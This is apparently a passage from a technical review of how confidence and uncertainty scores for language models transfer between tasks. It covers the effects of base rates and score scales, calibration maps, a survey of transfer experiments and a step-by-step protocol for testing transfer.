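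A calibration map fitted on the trivia answers also gives the translation a low confidence, because few short answers have a sequence probability as low as the translation's 0.18, and those that do are mostly bad guesses. The same problem can occur within a single task if the prompt asks for full sentences instead of short answers, since this lengthens the outputs and lowers their sequence probabilities.

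Perplexity doesn't have this problem, but other scores have scales that depend on the set-up. The maximum discrete semantic entropy is ln 10, or 2.30, for ten samples and ln 5, or 1.61, for five. A threshold of 1.8 that worked with ten samples would never reject anything with five.

### Base rate: the same score, with more errors

A hypothetical method marks each answer as safe or doubtful. On two tasks, it marks 60% of the right answers and 20% of the wrong ones as safe, so its AUROC is 0.70 on both. Each task has 1,000 questions, but the model gets 750 right on the easy task and 250 on the hard one.

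| Task | Safe: right, wrong | Accuracy if safe | Doubtful: right, wrong | Accuracy if doubtful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 450, 50 | 90% | 300, 200 | 60% |
| Hard | 150, 150 | 50% | 100, 600 | 14% |

A calibration map fitted on the easy task gives 90% confidence to every answer the method marks safe. On the hard task, only half of the answers marked safe are right. The method separates right answers from wrong ones equally well on both tasks, but the hard task has many more wrong answers that it could mark safe by mistake.

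Bayes' rule gives the general relationship. For a score s,

P(right | s) / P(wrong | s) = [P(s | right) / P(s | wrong)] × [P(right) / P(wrong)]

The first factor on the right describes how the method behaves, and for a safe answer it is 0.6 / 0.2 = 3. The second is the odds of being right before seeing the score. On the easy task these are 3 to 1, so the odds after seeing the score are 9 to 1, or a 90% chance of being right. On the hard task they start at 1 to 3 and become 1 to 1, or 50%.

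A model's accuracy often varies widely between benchmarks. *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata, 2026) reports that Qwen3-8B was 75% accurate on MMLU-Pro, 62% on TriviaQA and 21% on PopQA.

If only the base rate of correct answers changes, the correct Platt map keeps its slope a, and its intercept b changes by the difference in log-odds between the two base rates. *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (Ma, Schell and colleagues, 2026) reports Platt maps fitted to P(True) on the mathematics problems of GSM8K and on a harder set called GSMHard. Llama 3.1 8B got 82% right on GSM8K and 35% on GSMHard, so b should fall by 2.16. It fell by 2.22, and a barely changed, from 0.53 to 0.57. With these maps, a P(True) of 0.9 means an 84% chance of being right on GSM8K and a 38% chance on GSMHard.

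The prediction was nearly as close for two of the other four models. For Qwen3-8B, however, b fell by 2.92, compared with the 1.68 predicted from the base rates, so something besides the base rate must have changed.

A calibration map fitted correctly to a hard task may leave a model with no answers confident enough to show. *Task-Aware Calibration* (2026) fitted separate maps on SimpleQA and TriviaQA. On SimpleQA, the maps for three of the four models lowered every confidence below the threshold for answering, so those models always abstained. On TriviaQA, confidences close to 1 stayed above the threshold.

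*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Moore, 2026) found that the 11 models tested did not lower their confidence enough on harder questions. They were more overconfident on hard tasks and underconfident on the easiest ones. A larger adjustment would make the base rate less of a problem.

### The link between score and error

Two tasks can have the same base rate of correct outputs and the same score scale but still need different mappings from score to probability of correctness. For example, when sampled answers to a trivia question vary widely, the model is usually guessing, but varied translations of a sentence may just be different good wordings.

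Suppose a model gets 75% of outputs right on both tasks, and "high spread" means a semantic entropy above 1. The shares in the second and third columns are invented, and the last two columns are calculated using Bayes' rule.

| Task | Right outputs with high spread | Wrong outputs with high spread | Accuracy at high spread | Accuracy at low spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 10% | 60% | 33% | 87% |
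| Translation | 60% | 75% | 71% | 83% |

A calibration map fitted on the trivia task gives a translation with high spread a confidence of 33%, when its chance of being right is 71%. An app that rejects everything below 50% confidence would throw out 64% of the translations, most of them good. The score is also worse at separating right from wrong outputs in translation, where its AUROC is 0.58, than in trivia, where it is 0.75.

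The link between confidence and correctness can even reverse, as with the old translation systems that gave copied source sentences a very high probability. Afrin and Shihab construct an extreme case to show that comparing accuracies doesn't reveal this reversal. Half the outputs have a confidence of 0.25 and half have 0.75. On the old task, 25% of the first group and 75% of the second are correct. On the new task, these percentages are swapped. Accuracy and average confidence are both 50% on each task, but on the new task each group's confidence is off by 50 percentage points.

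### The target: a chance or a grade

A calibration map learns to predict whatever the correctness function returns. If the function marks trivia answers right or wrong, about 80% of the answers given a confidence of 0.8 are right. If it scores translations with COMET, 0.8 is the expected COMET score, not the share of translations that are acceptable.

Suppose ten translations have the same uncertainty score, and COMET grades five of them 0.90 and five 0.70. A well-fitted map from uncertainty score to quality gives each one 0.80. If a translation needs 0.85 to be acceptable, each has a 50% chance of being acceptable, and if it needs only 0.65, each has a 100% chance. To show users the chance that an output is acceptable, a developer has to choose the required quality, label each calibration output as above or below it, and fit the map to those labels.

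The same problem can arise within question answering. On CoQA, Kuhn and colleagues' loosest rule for marking answers correct accepted 17 percentage points more of OPT-30B's answers than exact matching did. If a calibration map were fitted under one rule, its average confidence would be off by that much under the other.

### What a few labelled examples can repair

A small set of outputs from the new task can correct some of these faults.

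| What changed | What to collect | What it repairs | What may remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale | outputs without grades | a threshold that rejects a fixed share, such as the most uncertain 20% | wrong confidences, which need grades |
| Base rate | enough grades to estimate accuracy | the map, by shifting b | a threshold that now rejects too much or too little |
| Link between score and error | graded outputs across the range of scores | the map, by refitting it | poor ranking |
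| Target | grades from the new correctness function | the map, by refitting it | poor ranking under the new grades |

The correction is more precise when more outputs are graded. In the example with safe and doubtful answers, 50 graded outputs from the hard task put its accuracy at 25%, plus or minus 12 percentage points, so the corrected confidence for a safe answer could be anywhere from about 30% to 64%. With 200 graded outputs, the range narrows to between 41% and 58%.

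In tests by Ma and colleagues, 50 examples substantially reduced calibration error. Fewer were enough on the harder GSMHard dataset, because a small sample from an easy dataset may contain so few errors that overconfidence is hard to measure.

Simple maps are safer when there are very few labels. When Srey and colleagues tried their small network with only eight labels, it lowered ECE on TriviaQA by an average of 0.12, compared with 0.17 when they used all the labels. But on PopQA, the network with eight labels lowered the average AUROC by 0.51, so it must have largely reversed the ranking. Temperature scaling with a positive T can't reverse the ranking.

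Afrin and Shihab got their best average result from temperature scaling with 16 labels from the new task. It lowered the average MSE from 0.41 to 0.24, only slightly better than the 0.25 that a constant confidence of 0.5 would have scored. The original probabilities were so overconfident that pulling them towards 0.5 may account for most of the gain.

Without labels from the new task, no method can guarantee calibrated confidences unless it makes assumptions about that task. Afrin and Shihab prove this with two imaginary tasks whose inputs and scores look identical, but 25% of outputs are correct on one and 75% on the other. Any method must give the same confidences on both, so it is off by at least 25 percentage points on one of them. A common approach is to assume that only the base rate of correct outputs has changed and estimate it from the new scores. This worked in their simulation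 of exactly that change, but on real tasks it made confidences slightly worse on average.

Comparing the average confidence with an estimate of accuracy gives a quick check of calibration. The average calibration error is at least as large as the gap between them. If the average confidence is 0.80 and half the outputs are right, the error is at least 0.30. A gap of zero doesn't show that the score is calibrated, because errors in opposite directions can cancel.

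### When the score has too little information

Srey and colleagues prove a limit that no amount of labelling can remove. It uses mutual information, I, which measures how much the score reduces the uncertainty about whether an output is right. If right and wrong outputs have the same distribution of scores, I is zero. With p for the share of right outputs,

|AUROC − 0.5| ≤ √( I / (2p(1 − p)) )

The proof first shows that AUROC can't be further from 0.5 than the distance between the score distributions for right and wrong outputs. It then uses Pinsker's inequality to show that this distance must be small when I is small.

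In the invented translation example, p is 0.75 and I is 0.0095 nats, compared with 0.56 nats for a score that always identified the errors. AUROC can therefore exceed 0.5 by at most √(0.0095 / 0.375), or 0.16, which limits it to 0.66. A map can't raise this limit, because its only input is the score and it can't add information about correctness.

Ma and colleagues' tests of a small DeepSeek-R1 model show that a score can be well calibrated and still nearly useless. On GSM8K, Platt scaling reduced the ECE of P(True) from 0.32 to 0.02, but the fitted slope was only 0.054. Raising P(True) from 0.5 to 0.99 therefore raises the scaled confidence only from 61% to 67%. The model answered 65% of the questions correctly, so scaling gives almost every answer a confidence close to the model's overall accuracy.

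The bound doesn't work in reverse. A score with an AUROC of 0.5 may still contain useful information, for example if errors are concentrated at both ends of the scale. With Qwen3-4B on TriviaQA, Srey and colleagues' network raised the AUROC of semantic entropy from 0.50 to 0.65. A map that only preserves or reverses the order of the scores would have left it at 0.50.

If a score contains little information, ranking answers better requires another source of information. Srey and colleagues found that a network given two uncertainty scores often ranked answers better, especially when the scores came from different kinds of method, such as hidden states and verbalised confidence.

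### How pooling tasks hides the fault

A map can be perfectly calibrated on a mixture of tasks and miscalibrated on every task in it. Combining the easy and hard tasks from the base-rate example gives 800 safe answers, of which 600 are right, and 1,200 doubtful answers, of which 400 are right. A map fitted on this mixture therefore assigns 75% to safe answers and 33% to doubtful ones.

| Test data | Safe: confidence, accuracy | Doubtful: confidence, accuracy | ECE |
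|---|---|---|---|
| Both tasks | 75%, 75% | 33%, 33% | 0 |
| Easy task | 75%, 90% | 33%, 60% | 0.21 |
| Hard task | 75%, 50% | 33%, 14% | 0.21 |

The map is underconfident on the easy task and overconfident on the hard one, and the errors cancel exactly in the mixture. They no longer cancel if the proportions change, such as when users ask a larger share of hard questions than the test set contained.

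Vashurin and colleagues fitted each calibration map on training data from all their tasks together and tested it on the combined test data. Binning and isotonic regression had a much lower MSE than linear and quantile scaling. But the translations had far higher grades than the summaries, so a map could achieve a low MSE just by assigning higher confidence to translations. Testing each dataset separately, which their benchmark also allows, would show whether the confidences are right for either task.

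Errors can cancel within a single dataset too. After Fedorova and colleagues corrected Qwen3-8B's confidence for each topic in MMLU, 87 of its answers on computer security had a confidence between 70% and 80%. Their average confidence was 76.1%, close to their accuracy of 74.7%. But in 34 of them, the model's written reasoning had treated more than one answer as plausible, and only half of these were right, compared with 91% of the other 53.

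One remedy is multicalibration, which requires confidences to be accurate within each of several groups that may overlap. An algorithm finds the group and confidence level where the squared gap between confidence and accuracy, multiplied by the share of outputs affected, is largest. It replaces that confidence with the accuracy there and repeats until the remaining errors are small. On TriviaQA, a single calibration map for all answers had a mean squared error of 0.209. Adding groups based on topic lowered it to 0.185, and adding groups based on the model's reasoning lowered it to 0.163.

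Tasks can serve as groups in the same way if each has enough graded outputs. A task missing from the calibration data has none, so how well calibrated its confidences are still depends on how closely it resembles the other tasks.

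## What experiments on transfer between tasks found

Researchers have mostly tested transfer between short-answer question sets. Confidence estimates fitted or trained on one set usually match accuracy on another set better than raw scores do, but not as well as they match it on the original set. The gap between confidence and accuracy is largest when the model gets far fewer questions right on the new set than on the original. There is almost no evidence about transfer to translation or summarisation.

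The source task is used to fit a calibration map or train a method, and the target task is used to test it.

### From one set of facts to another

The questions in TriviaQA, PopQA and SciQ (a set of science questions) all have short factual answers. Srey and colleagues fitted their small network on each dataset and tested it on all three, using answers from Ministral-3-8B. The table gives the ECE, averaged over ten uncertainty scores.

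| Target | Raw scores | Map from TriviaQA | Map from SciQ | Map from PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.27 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.21 |
| SciQ | 0.33 | 0.13 | 0.06 | 0.19 |
| PopQA | 0.35 | 0.26 | 0.17 | 0.14 |

On average, the ECE was 0.32 for the raw scores, 0.18 with a map from another dataset and 0.10 with a map from the target dataset. A map from another dataset therefore achieved a little over 60% of the improvement that a map from the target dataset did. Some of the raw scores, such as perplexity, aren't probabilities, so almost any sensible rescaling lowers their ECE, which explains part of the improvement.

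Transfer to and from PopQA was weaker. Srey and colleagues suggest that this is because PopQA has so many obscure subjects. PopQA's lower base rate probably contributes too.

AUROC hardly changed on average. The paper reports an average gain of 0.0024, but that is the sum of the six changes, and their average is 0.0004. The largest loss was 0.06, for the map from SciQ to PopQA. Unlike a Platt map, the network can learn a curve that both rises and falls, and the shape it learns may fit only the source dataset.

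The same experiments show how many target labels it takes to match a map borrowed from another dataset. On TriviaQA, the map from SciQ lowered ECE by 0.145. A map fitted on 64 TriviaQA answers lowered it by 0.13, and one fitted on 128 lowered it by 0.16, so matching the SciQ map would take roughly 100 labels. The map from PopQA lowered ECE by only 0.065, about half as much as a map fitted on eight TriviaQA answers.

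A single good transfer result can be misleading. Srey and colleagues also tested CUE, an earlier method that uses a separate text model to adjust the score. CUE had an ECE of 0.05 on TriviaQA when they trained it on SciQ, but 0.16 when they trained it on TriviaQA itself. This difference alone doesn't show that science questions are better training data for trivia.

### From recall to reading

CoQA differs from TriviaQA in supplying a passage. In *Uncertainty Estimation and Quantification for LLMs*, Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024) trained a supervised estimator on each dataset and tested it on both. The estimator is a random forest (an average of many decision trees) that uses hidden states and token probabilities to predict whether an answer is right. The language models are old, so the AUROCs below are mainly of historical interest.

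| Model | Target | Best untrained score | Estimator from the other dataset | Estimator from the same dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | TriviaQA | 0.862 | 0.861 | 0.882 |
| Gemma 7B | CoQA | 0.725 | 0.730 | 0.762 |
| Llama 2 7B | TriviaQA | 0.773 | 0.881 | 0.897 |
| Llama 2 7B | CoQA | 0.603 | 0.764 | 0.807 |
| Llama 3 8B | TriviaQA | 0.853 | 0.863 | 0.874 |
| Llama 3 8B | CoQA | 0.716 | 0.725 | 0.769 |

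Moving the estimator from CoQA to TriviaQA lowered its performance by 0.01 to 0.02, and moving it from TriviaQA to CoQA lowered it by 0.03 to 0.04. For Gemma 7B and Llama 3 8B, these losses removed at least half of the estimator's lead over the best untrained score, and usually much more. On CoQA, the lead for Llama 3 8B shrank from 0.053 to 0.009. For Llama 2 7B, however, the estimator still led by more than 0.10 after transfer. The comparison slightly favours the untrained scores, because the best one was picked using the test results.

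The drop was smaller when both tasks had the same format. Liu and colleagues split the MMLU exam subjects into two groups, trained the estimator on one and tested it on the other, and its AUROC fell by at most 0.025. They also tested the estimator on WMT14 translations, where its AUROC was 0.75 to 0.86, but they had trained it on WMT14 too, so this did not test transfer. The transfer results measure ranking, not calibration.

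### From mathematics to facts

Several groups now train models to state their confidence while learning mathematics by reinforcement learning. A program checks each answer and rewards the correct ones. The groups then test the models on factual questions, which depend much more on recall.

In *CALIBER*, Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026) trained models with 7 and 30 billion parameters on 30,000 problems with numerical answers. The model outputs one confidence before reasoning and another after answering. It earns more reward the closer the first is to its success rate across attempts at the problem, and the closer the second is to 1 if the answer is right or 0 if it is wrong.

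The table shows results for the second confidence. "Before" refers to a version that had learned only the output format. GPQA is a set of hard multiple-choice science questions. The last column, calculated from the accuracies, shows the MSE the model would get if it gave every answer the same confidence, equal to its accuracy.

| Model | Target | Accuracy | ECE before, after | AUROC before, after | MSE after | MSE of the constant |
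|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | mathematics | 78% | 0.21, 0.03 | 0.64, 0.81 | 0.13 | 0.17 |
| 7B | GPQA | 38% | 0.42, 0.09 | 0.58, 0.59 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| 7B | TriviaQA | 63% | 0.28, 0.08 | 0.76, 0.81 | 0.17 | 0.23 |
| 7B | SimpleQA | 5% | 0.72, 0.30 | 0.59, 0.67 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| 30B | mathematics | 82% | 0.14, 0.02 | 0.61, 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.15 |
| 30B | GPQA | 58% | 0.25, 0.03 | 0.63, 0.73 | 0.21 | 0.24 |
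| 30B | TriviaQA | 57% | 0.30, 0.11 | 0.60, 0.86 | 0.17 | 0.25 |
| 30B | SimpleQA | 5% | 0.89, 0.40 | 0.58, 0.67 | 0.21 | 0.05 |

Training on mathematics with a reward for accurate confidence lowered ECE on every target. The reward was needed, because training only for correct answers raised ECE on TriviaQA to 0.32 for the smaller model and 0.42 for the larger one.

The 30B model is about equally accurate on GPQA and TriviaQA, but its ECE is 0.03 on GPQA and 0.11 on TriviaQA. This suggests that moving from reasoning to recall worsens calibration somewhat even when accuracy stays about the same. The fall in accuracy on SimpleQA worsens it much more. Both models are right about 5% of the time there, and their MSE is more than three times that of the constant. Assigning zero confidence to every answer would give a lower MSE than either model's.

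Good calibration on the source task doesn't guarantee good transfer. Finlay and colleagues also trained a version of CALIBER with the targets of its two rewards swapped. For the 7B model, this version's ECE was slightly lower than CALIBER's on mathematics (0.024 against 0.028), but higher on TriviaQA (0.13 against 0.08) and SimpleQA (0.53 against 0.30).

### Stated confidence or a probe?

Two direct comparisons, taken together, do not show that confidence stated in words transfers better between tasks than a probe does. One might expect it to, because a probe depends on a model's hidden states, which may be quite different for a calculation and a trivia question.

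Ni, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Experience, Separate Learning*, trained a probe called CoCal on answers that Qwen3-8B produced throughout its training on mathematics. They compared it with RLCR and DCPO, two methods that train the model's stated confidence, and with a probe of the same design trained on new answers from the finished model. Their factual questions come from five datasets, including PopQA.

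Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen3-4B to state its confidence. They compared its stated confidence with the predictions of a critic, a network that predicts the reward during reinforcement learning and can serve as a kind of probe. They tested both on very hard mathematics problems and on SimpleQA, and measured calibration with a smoothed expected calibration error (ECE) that doesn't use bins.

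| Model | Source of the confidence | Calibration error: mathematics, facts | AUROC: mathematics, facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | CoCal probe | 0.10, 0.10 | 0.90, 0.73 |
| Qwen3-8B | probe trained afterwards | 0.12, 0.18 | 0.87, 0.67 |
| Qwen3-8B | statement, RLCR | 0.11, 0.35 | 0.86, 0.67 |
| Qwen3-8B | statement, DCPO | 0.14, 0.48 | 0.83, 0.62 |
| Qwen3-8B | agreement among ten answers | 0.13, 0.32 | 0.90, 0.74 |
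| Qwen3-4B | statement | 0.18, 0.46 | 0.90, 0.70 |
| Qwen3-4B | critic | 0.06, 0.67 | 0.88, 0.73 |

(The two probes for Qwen3-8B each have two versions. The calibration errors are for versions that also learned how often the model solves each problem, and the AUROCs for versions that learned only from right-or-wrong marks.)

For Qwen3-8B, the probes were much better calibrated on facts than the stated confidences. For Qwen3-4B, the critic was the better calibrated of the two on mathematics but the worse on facts, though it still ranked the factual answers slightly better. These results don't show that either stated confidences or probes transfer better in general.

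AUROC fell by 0.15 to 0.21 for every method in the table. It fell by 0.17 for agreement among ten answers, even though this method involves no training on mathematics that could fail to transfer. Much of the fall for the trained methods therefore probably occurred because right and wrong factual answers are harder to tell apart.

CoCal's low ECE should also be read with some caution. On two of the five factual datasets, the model got 32% and 34% of the questions right, and CoCal's ECE was 0.04 and 0.03. Assigning 35% confidence to every answer would have given an ECE at least as low on both. On a third dataset, where the model got 57% right, CoCal's average confidence was 44% and its ECE was 0.14.

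*Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (Kale, 2026) found that probes did not transfer reliably between subjects. The experiments used five open models and nine datasets, three each for facts, logic and mathematics. Before the model answers, the probe uses only the hidden states for the question to predict the confidence that another probe would give after the answer. With 500 training examples, the average ECE was 0.19 on new questions from the same dataset and 0.27 on a different dataset from the same subject. Between subjects, the method had no consistent advantage over an ordinary probe trained on the question alone.

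A large change in base rate can't explain this failure, because Kale selected the examples so that accuracy was between 35% and 65%. In that range, a constant confidence of 50% would have had an ECE of at most 0.15. By that standard, the probes were already poorly calibrated before they were applied to another subject.

The results from Kale and from Ni and colleagues are compatible because their methods differed. CoCal uses the hidden states for the whole answer and was trained on data from a collection of about 40,000 problems, with several answers to each. Kale's probes used only the question and were trained on at most 500 examples. An experiment that changed one of these factors at a time could show which matters.

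### From rating one answer to comparing two

Transfer can also fail when the subject stays the same but the model has to express its confidence differently. In *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025) trained GPT-4.1-mini and Llama 3.1 70B on two confidence tasks. In one, the model answers a question and gives its confidence as a number. In the other, it sees two questions and picks the one it is more likely to answer correctly.

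The training questions came from TriviaQA, GSM8K and MMLU-Pro. For each question, the researchers sampled ten answers and measured how often the most common one appeared. They set the target confidence to the model's actual accuracy at that level of agreement. They then tested the models on questions about common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), medicine (MetaMedQA) and law (LegalBench). The table gives the ECE of GPT-4.1-mini's numerical confidence.

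| Target | Before | Trained to give a number | Trained to compare | Trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| MetaMedQA | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.15 |
| LegalBench | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.15 |

Training on numbers improved calibration in medicine and law but made it worse on TruthfulQA. AUROC rose by about 0.05 on all three. The ECE was 0.04 to 0.08 on new questions from the training datasets, so the confidences were again much less well calibrated on unfamiliar material.

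Training models to compare questions didn't improve their numerical confidences on average, and they got no better at comparing questions after training on numerical confidences. This is surprising, because a model that can correctly give 90% for one question and 60% for another has the information it needs to choose between them. Training on both tasks gave the best numerical confidences for both models, but it left Llama worse at comparing questions than training on comparisons alone did.

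Transfer also depended on the number of source datasets. Models that learned to compare questions from only one dataset improved little or not at all on the others.

### Hard and easy tasks

Moore and colleagues looked at difficulty separately from subject. They told 11 models a person's sex and current age, and asked them to guess the person's age at death and state the chance that the guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. US life tables give the true chance. For the one-year range, the average stated confidence was 34% and the true chance was 10%. With wider ranges, the models tended to be underconfident.

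The researchers also calculated how quickly overconfidence grows as questions get harder. If the guesses are close to the best possible, a slope of 0 means confidence follows difficulty fully, and a slope of 1 means confidence doesn't respond at all. The average slope was 0.17 for the five models sold as reasoning models and 0.73 for the six chat models. Claude Haiku 3, a small model from 2024, had a slope of almost exactly 1. Current models may adjust their confidence better.

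If the gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy changes sharply with task difficulty, a recalibration map fitted on one task is likely to work poorly on another. Suppose a model always states 80% confidence but gets 60% right on a hard task and 95% right on an easy one. A map fitted on the hard task lowers the stated confidence to 60%. On the easy task, this increases the model's underconfidence from 15 percentage points to 35.

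### Translation and summarisation are mostly untested

None of these experiments fits a map on question answering and tests it on translation or summarisation, or the reverse. Srey and colleagues leave tasks other than question answering to future work. Ren and colleagues come closer by testing on unfamiliar kinds of text, but the task was still summarisation, and they measured ranking rather than calibration. Experiments that hold out all of translation or summarisation appear to be rare.

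The calibration experiment in the LM-Polygraph benchmark covers question answering, translation and summarisation, but it doesn't test transfer between them. Vashurin and colleagues pooled the tasks, so the fitting data already contained graded translations and summaries, and the results don't show how well the calibration would work on a task outside the mixture.

The result could be much worse if the map were fitted without summaries. Suppose such a map gives a confidence of 0.8 to a typical XSum summary from Mistral, with an AlignScore of 0.07. The squared error is 0.73², or 0.53, compared with 0.18 for a constant confidence of 0.5. Nobody seems to have published the real figure, although the benchmark has the data needed to calculate it.

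### How to test transfer

1. Hold out a whole task. If translation is the target, leave out both WMT14 and WMT19, because they have the same format and similar lengths. Fit the map on the other tasks with equal weight for each, then repeat with a different task held out. Recall, reading, translation and summarisation make four experiments. Also test pairs of tasks in both directions, since moving from TriviaQA to CoQA cost more than moving back.

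2. Make every other choice before looking at the target results. This includes the uncertainty method, the prompt, the number of samples, the type of map and the threshold. Finlay and colleagues, for example, used mathematics to choose which stage of training to test, then kept that choice for all the other datasets.

3. Give confidence the same meaning on every task. If it is the chance that an output is acceptable, check the grade required of translations and summaries against human judgements.

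4. Keep at least 1,000 graded target outputs for testing, and preferably 2,000. A small test set makes even perfect confidences look wrong. With 200 outputs spread evenly over ten bins, a perfectly calibrated method would have an ECE of about 0.07 by chance alone. With 2,000 it would be about 0.02.

5. Compare the borrowed map with four alternatives on the same outputs: the raw scores, a constant equal to the source accuracy, a constant equal to the target accuracy, and a map fitted on plenty of target labels. A convenient summary is

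   skill = 1 − (MSE of the method / MSE of a constant equal to the target accuracy)

   A skill of 0 is no better than the constant. CALIBER's 7B model has a skill of 0.26 on TriviaQA and −2.4 on SimpleQA.

6. Find out how many labels the borrowed map is worth. Fit new maps on 16, 50, 100, 200 and 400 target outputs that aren't in the test set, and repeat each size with several random draws. In Kale's experiments, the gains levelled off at about 300 to 400 examples.

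7. Choose the number of labels to collect by counting right and wrong outputs separately. With few labels, keep the slope of a Platt map and change only its intercept b, whose standard error is at least about

   √(1/right + 1/wrong)

With 50 labelled outputs, half of them right, this is 0.28, or about 7 percentage points for a confidence near 50%. With 200 labelled outputs, 95% of them right, it is 0.32, because only ten are wrong. A sensible minimum is 25 right and 25 wrong outputs to shift the map, and a few hundred labelled outputs in total to refit it.

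8. Report AUROC or PRR separately from calibration, and include a score that needs no training, such as MSP or DegMat. If its AUROC falls as much as that of the trained method, the target task is probably just harder to rank.

9. Apply the old threshold to the new task, and report the share of outputs it accepts and how many of those are good.
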